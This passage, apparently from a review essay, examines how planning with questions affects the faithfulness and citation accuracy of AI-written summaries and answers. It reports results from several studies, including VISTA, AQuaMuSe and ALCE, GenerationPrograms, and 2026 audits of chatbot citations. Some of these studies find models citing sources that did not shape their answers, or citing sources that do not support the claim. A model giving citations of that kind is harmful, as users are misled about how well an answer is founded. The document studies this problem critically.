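Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *What Is That Talk About?*, tested planning on VISTA, a dataset they built from 18,599 recorded talks at AI conferences. The model takes a recorded talk as input and writes the abstract of the paper. OpenAI's o1 wrote the training plans, which have one question for each sentence of the real abstract and no answers. As in the best lay-summary system, one model learned to generate the plan and another to write from it.

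The base model was mPLUG-Owl3, an open model that takes video as input. Planning raised its score on FactVC, which measures whether a text agrees with a video, from 71.94 to 75.41. When the researchers trained only the planner and left the writing model as it was, the score rose from 42.07 to 47.37. The real abstracts scored 88.54, so planning closed only about a fifth of the gap between the fully trained model and human authors. Switching to another open model, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, raised the score to 73.42 without any plan, nearly half the gain from planning.

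Three raters then scored the output for 50 videos. They rated the planned abstracts significantly more faithful than those of the other models, though significantly worse than the real ones. This result agrees with the lay-summary study and comes from a larger sample. It supports plans made of questions but does not show whether adding answers would help.

Both studies also tried plans built around the wrong content, and some did worse than no plan. In the lay-summary study, questions about sentences that were not explanations lowered VeriScore on all three datasets, for example from 0.56 to 0.49 on SciNews. On VISTA, training on questions about only the last three sentences of the abstract lowered FactVC from 71.94 to 63.82. The gain evidently depends on choosing the right questions, not just on adding a stage of generation.

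### Stronger models

Planning has made text more faithful with LongT5, Mistral-7B and mPLUG-Owl3, each of which was trained to plan. All three are weak by the standards of late 2026, so these studies offer little evidence about stronger models. The 2025 papers included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only without plans or training on the task. Their lower scores therefore reflect the lack of training at least as much as the lack of plans. On VISTA, for instance, o1 scored 51.36 on FactVC, well above the 42.07 that mPLUG-Owl3 scored without training. A fair test would compare the same strong model with and without a plan.

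*Visual Storytelling with Question-Answer Plans* comes closest to such a test. Its main model, BART-base, has only 140 million parameters and wrote stories about sequences of five photographs. Across 100 stories, raters compared the iterative version with one that had no plan. They preferred the planned story for its fit to the pictures in 45% of comparisons and the unplanned one in 42%, with the rest tied. Planning had a larger effect on how interesting the stories were (56% to 38%). Since inventing details is part of storytelling, this is weak evidence about summaries.

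GPT-3.5 also wrote a blueprint before each story, prompted with examples rather than trained. It followed its plans less closely than the much smaller BART model did, with a grounding score of 35 compared with 52. Still, the share of its words that matched things a program had detected in the photographs rose from 10.8% without a blueprint to 14.7% with one. A blueprint may therefore help a model that is only prompted to plan, even if the model follows it loosely.

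## Adding citations to question plans

A blueprint shows what a model planned to write, but not which part of the source supports it. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, a 2024 paper by Constanza Fierro, Reinald Kim Amplayo and five colleagues, including Narayan and Lapata, adapts the end-to-end model to cite its sources. The model reads a search query and ten web passages, then generates a plan, followed by an answer whose sentences end with passage numbers.

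The new plans contain one question for each sentence and no answers. Because the answer no longer has to be a noun phrase or name, a question can also call for an explanation.

### Generated and copied questions

Fierro and colleagues trained two versions on AQuaMuSe, with LongT5 as the base model. The abstractive model writes its own questions. Its training plans come from two question generators, which each produce ten questions for every sentence of the reference answer and ten more for the whole answer. For each sentence, a program keeps the question that shares the most words with that sentence.

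The extractive model copies its questions from the input. Before it runs, a program generates questions from each passage and attaches the best five, so the model receives up to 50 candidate questions along with the passages. To build the training plans, a classifier discards questions that the reference answer doesn't address, and the program again picks one per sentence by word overlap. This takes more computing because every passage needs its own questions.

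Each question can be traced to the passage it came from. For example, one query asks what is special about the pulmonary arteries and veins, and its reference answer has three sentences. The first and third questions in the training plan came from passage 5, and the second came from passage 1. In principle, the plan could therefore serve as the list of citations.

### Citations for training

The reference answers in AQuaMuSe have no citations, so the researchers added them automatically. They used an entailment classifier to estimate how strongly each passage supported each sentence, then cited the passage with the highest score. A sentence that combines facts from two passages therefore cites only one of them, and any mistakes the classifier makes end up in the models' training data.

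The researchers measured citation correctness with AutoAIS, which uses a classifier to judge whether the passages a sentence cites entail it. The score is the share of sentences with citations that pass this test.

The researchers tried several places for the citations. The table also shows the share of plan questions that the cited passages answer.

| Model | Where the citations go | Questions answered | AutoAIS |
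|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive | After each sentence | 92.27 | 74.16 |
| Abstractive | After each sentence, with references to plan questions | 92.95 | 60.86 |
| Abstractive | After each question in the plan | 93.67 | 61.49 |
| Extractive | After each sentence | 97.97 | 74.35 |
| Extractive | Nowhere; inferred from each question's origin | 98.20 | 63.79 |

Ordinary citations after each sentence worked best. The last row tests whether a question's origin can replace a citation, and for over a third of the sentences it could not. The pulmonary example suggests why. Its second sentence states that four main veins, two from each lung, drain into the left atrium, but the corresponding question asks only where the veins drain. A passage can answer that without mentioning how many there are.

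### Results on AQuaMuSe

The comparison model is a LongT5 trained on the same data to cite sources, but it writes no plan. Raters also checked the citations in 50 answers from each model.

| Measure | No plan | Abstractive | Extractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 72.64 | 74.16 | 74.35 |
| Raters: fully supported (%) | 46.91 | 49.41 | 58.28 |
| Raters: unsupported (%) | 46.91 | 43.64 | 36.90 |
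| Entailment score | 86.73 | 88.05 | 88.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 63.72 | 63.49 | 72.98 |

Planning made almost no difference to AutoAIS scores. But AutoAIS uses the same classifier that chose the training citations, so a model that has learned the classifier's mistakes can score well by repeating them. The human ratings are the stronger check. For the model without a plan, the share of sentences that raters found fully supported was 26 percentage points lower than the share AutoAIS found, and for the extractive model it was 16 points lower.

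The extractive model got the highest ratings, and its lead over both others was statistically significant. The abstractive model beat the one without a plan by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 50 answers. Planning alone thus seems to have improved the citations little, and the improvement came with questions tied to passages.

Even that improvement could come from either the plan or the input. The extractive model's input included 50 extra questions, which showed what each passage could answer. Its ROUGE-L score was nine points higher than the others', so these questions probably helped it choose content. The paper doesn't include a fair control, which would be a model that gets the same questions but writes no plan.

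The plan was again useful because it could be checked. A program removed the abstractive model's questions that the passages could not answer, and the model then wrote from the remaining questions. This raised AutoAIS from 74.16 to 81.25, more than four times the gain from adding the plan, although raters did not assess the filtered answers.

The extractive model also followed its plans less closely. Its sentences answered 80% of their questions, compared with 94% for the abstractive model. For a query about regular files and pipes in Unix, one of its plan questions was "what type of files are created when a backup is made to a pipe?" For that question, it wrote that a file in Unix-like systems is either a regular file or a named pipe. This doesn't mention backups, and it is wrong, since directories are files too.

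### The transfer test

To test whether the models could cite sources on unfamiliar material, Fierro and colleagues ran the abstractive model on ALCE without further training. ALCE is a citation benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, ELI5 has questions that need explanations, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. Fierro and colleagues left out the extractive model because they assumed that no question generator would be available for the new passages.

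Raters checked 100 answers from ASQA and ELI5. They judged 88.11% of the cited sentences from the 3-billion-parameter blueprint model fully supported, compared with 76.51% for ChatGPT and 43.97% for Vicuna-13B, an open model. The ChatGPT model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompted with a few examples.

However, the blueprint model's answers were less complete. Its average score for answer correctness, which mostly measures how much of the expected content an answer includes, was 17.3, against 24.4 for ChatGPT. On ASQA it scored 33.8, slightly above the 32.4 of a ChatGPT version that could search, but on ELI5 its answers conveyed only 5.2% of the reference claims, compared with 18.6% for the same ChatGPT version. Citing correctly may be easier when a model includes only what a passage states outright, even if the user needs something else. On QAMPARI its automatic citation score fell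 to 10.8, and the raters saw no answers from that dataset.

Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a model without a plan on ALCE, so the test cannot separate the effect of planning from that of training on answers with citations. The researchers suspect that the training explains the result, and the AQuaMuSe ratings support this view. An abstractive plan added only 2.5 points there, so it is unlikely to account for most of the lead of nearly 12 points over ChatGPT.

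### Citations added after the fact

All these figures concern citation correctness. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a correct citation can still mislead. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then find a retrieved document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, but the document did not influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected what the model wrote.

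Whether a citation is faithful matters most when a user can't easily judge the source, as with legal or medical documents. A citation suggests that the model worked from the document, so an unfaithful one makes the answer look better founded than it is.

Their experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions with citations, using five documents for each question. The researchers then took a cited phrase from an answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it without context to the end of a different document. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase. Such a citation suggests that the model was just matching words, because the phrase alone doesn't support the answer.

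When the altered document was random, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for those it had cited for something else. The abstract describes the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is easy to misread as the share of unfaithful citations in normal use. The figure is how often the model cited a document deliberately altered to induce an unfaithful citation, in the setting where this worked most often.

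The experiment also doesn't show where the answers came from. A model could take "Emperor penguin" from one document and cite another that contains the same words. The citation would be careless, but the answer would still rest on the retrieved text. The prompt had Command R+ write its answer first without citations and then again with them, which could encourage this kind of matching. The researchers acknowledge that one model is a narrow basis for general claims. Still, the results with random documents are strong evidence that some citations depend on little more than shared words.

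An extractive plan addresses part of the objection. The model copies a question from a particular passage before it writes the sentence, which leaves a record of where the question came from. In the library example, "When did the library reopen?" might come from the council notice. But the record doesn't show where the answer came from. The model also reads nine other passages and may have learned a date in training, so it could have taken the answer from any of these. And in the version that scored best, the model adds the citation at the end of the sentence, just as a model without a plan does.

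Wallat and colleagues propose a condition that would allow a direct test. If a researcher changed the date in the notice, a model that relied on the notice should change its answer or draw on different evidence. Fierro and colleagues did not test their models this way, so it remains unknown whether the models' citations are faithful in this sense.

### Writing from the cited text

Another approach is to choose the evidence first and write each sentence from it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), an early example, selects content from the sources and then combines the pieces into sentences, so the citations are chosen before the writing begins.

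*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch et al., 2025) made this more flexible. It prompts GPT-4o to write a short program instead of an answer, with one line for each sentence of the eventual answer. Each line names numbered source sentences and an operation, such as paraphrasing one, compressing one or fusing several, and can add an instruction. For the question of whether public schools should teach about religion, one line fuses sentences 6 and 7 with the instruction to "highlight the historical connection between religion and the advancement of sciences". A separate language model call carries out each operation using only the chosen sentences and any instruction, and the system cites those sentences automatically.

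The baseline is GPT-4o prompted to write an answer and its citations together. The scores below are F1 scores, which here combine precision (the share of citations that support their statements) and recall (the share of statements that their citations fully support). MultiNews is a dataset of news summaries, and LFQA, like ASQA, has questions that need long answers.

| Dataset | Baseline, citing documents | GenerationPrograms, citing documents | Baseline, citing sentences | GenerationPrograms, citing sentences |
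|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 62.7 | 87.1 | 54.2 | 79.4 |
| LFQA | 55.4 | 94.4 | 54.0 | 82.8 |
| MultiNews | 63.8 | 94.4 | 55.2 | 90.0 |

These gains are far larger than those from question plans, but much of the improvement comes from never omitting a citation. On LFQA, the baseline left 40% of its sentences uncited when it cited whole documents. In that setting, recall rose from 46.8 to 91.1, while precision rose from 88.2 to 99.2. Precision improved more on ASQA, from 67.3 to 85.1.

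Some of the ASQA gain is also possible without a program. When the researchers sampled five ordinary answers with sentence citations and kept the one with the best AutoAIS score, the baseline rose from 54.2 to 77.9, almost level with GenerationPrograms. But they used AutoAIS both to pick the answers and to grade them, the same kind of circularity as in the AQuaMuSe results. On LFQA, where they graded with GPT-4o, the same procedure reached only 69.3, well below GenerationPrograms' 82.8. This comparison avoids that circularity, though LFQA has just 45 questions.

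GenerationPrograms scored lower than the baseline on automatic measures of correctness, with exact match on ASQA falling from 44.0 to 41.0 and ROUGE-L on LFQA from 39.4 to 32.3. But when two people compared 25 LFQA answers from each method with the references, they rated GenerationPrograms higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.8. Its lower ROUGE-L score is probably due to a wordier style.

GenerationPrograms comes closer to citation faithfulness than an extractive plan, because the model is given only the cited text when it writes each sentence. The model can still add material from its training. The inputs entailed the output in 95.5% of operations on LFQA and 85.8% on ASQA, so about one ASQA output in seven went beyond its evidence. Wallat's objection also applies to the planning step, because GPT-4o reads all the documents when it writes the program and could pick sentences that agree with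 an answer it already has.

Wan and colleagues also apply the method to finished text by having GPT-4o write a program that would reproduce it. On LFQA, this achieved an F1 of 47.4 against human annotations of the relevant source sentences, compared with 7.8 for prompting for citations. A program written afterwards shows how someone could have produced the text, not how its author did, so Wan and colleagues go too far in presenting it as an explanation of how the text came about.

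### Citation accuracy in 2026

The version of ChatGPT in the ALCE comparison is more than three years old, and GPT-4o is also well behind current models. Several 2026 papers measured newer systems, but their tasks and definitions differ from ALCE's, so the figures do not show how much citation has improved since 2023.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums. Of the 761,495 citations they could check, 30.6% did not reflect their source. The rate across models ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9%, and GPT-5's was 42.3%. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all.

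More searching may make citations less reliable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a PwC study, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested models as research agents that write cited reports. Among the 11 leading commercial models, the share of cited claims that the source supported ranged from 39% to 77%. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Citation accuracy was higher on a 2025 benchmark cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

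Research systems that divide work among several agents can also introduce citation errors when one agent passes information to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source systems on 20 tasks. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% and 7.1% in the other two. In another test with 50 tasks, AI-Q scored 64.5%. Giving its writing agent the original snippets instead of another agent's notes raised this to 69.7%, and a one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Neither gain is certain, because the standard errors were three to four points.

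The newest study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), analysed everyday chatbot conversations donated by 613 users and also tested models directly. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, roughly 30% to 46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Another 14% to 53% were supported only by pages that the chatbot had retrieved but did not cite, and at least 15% to 20% were not supported by anything it retrieved. The uncited pages bear on Wallat's objection because the chatbot may have taken the claims from them.
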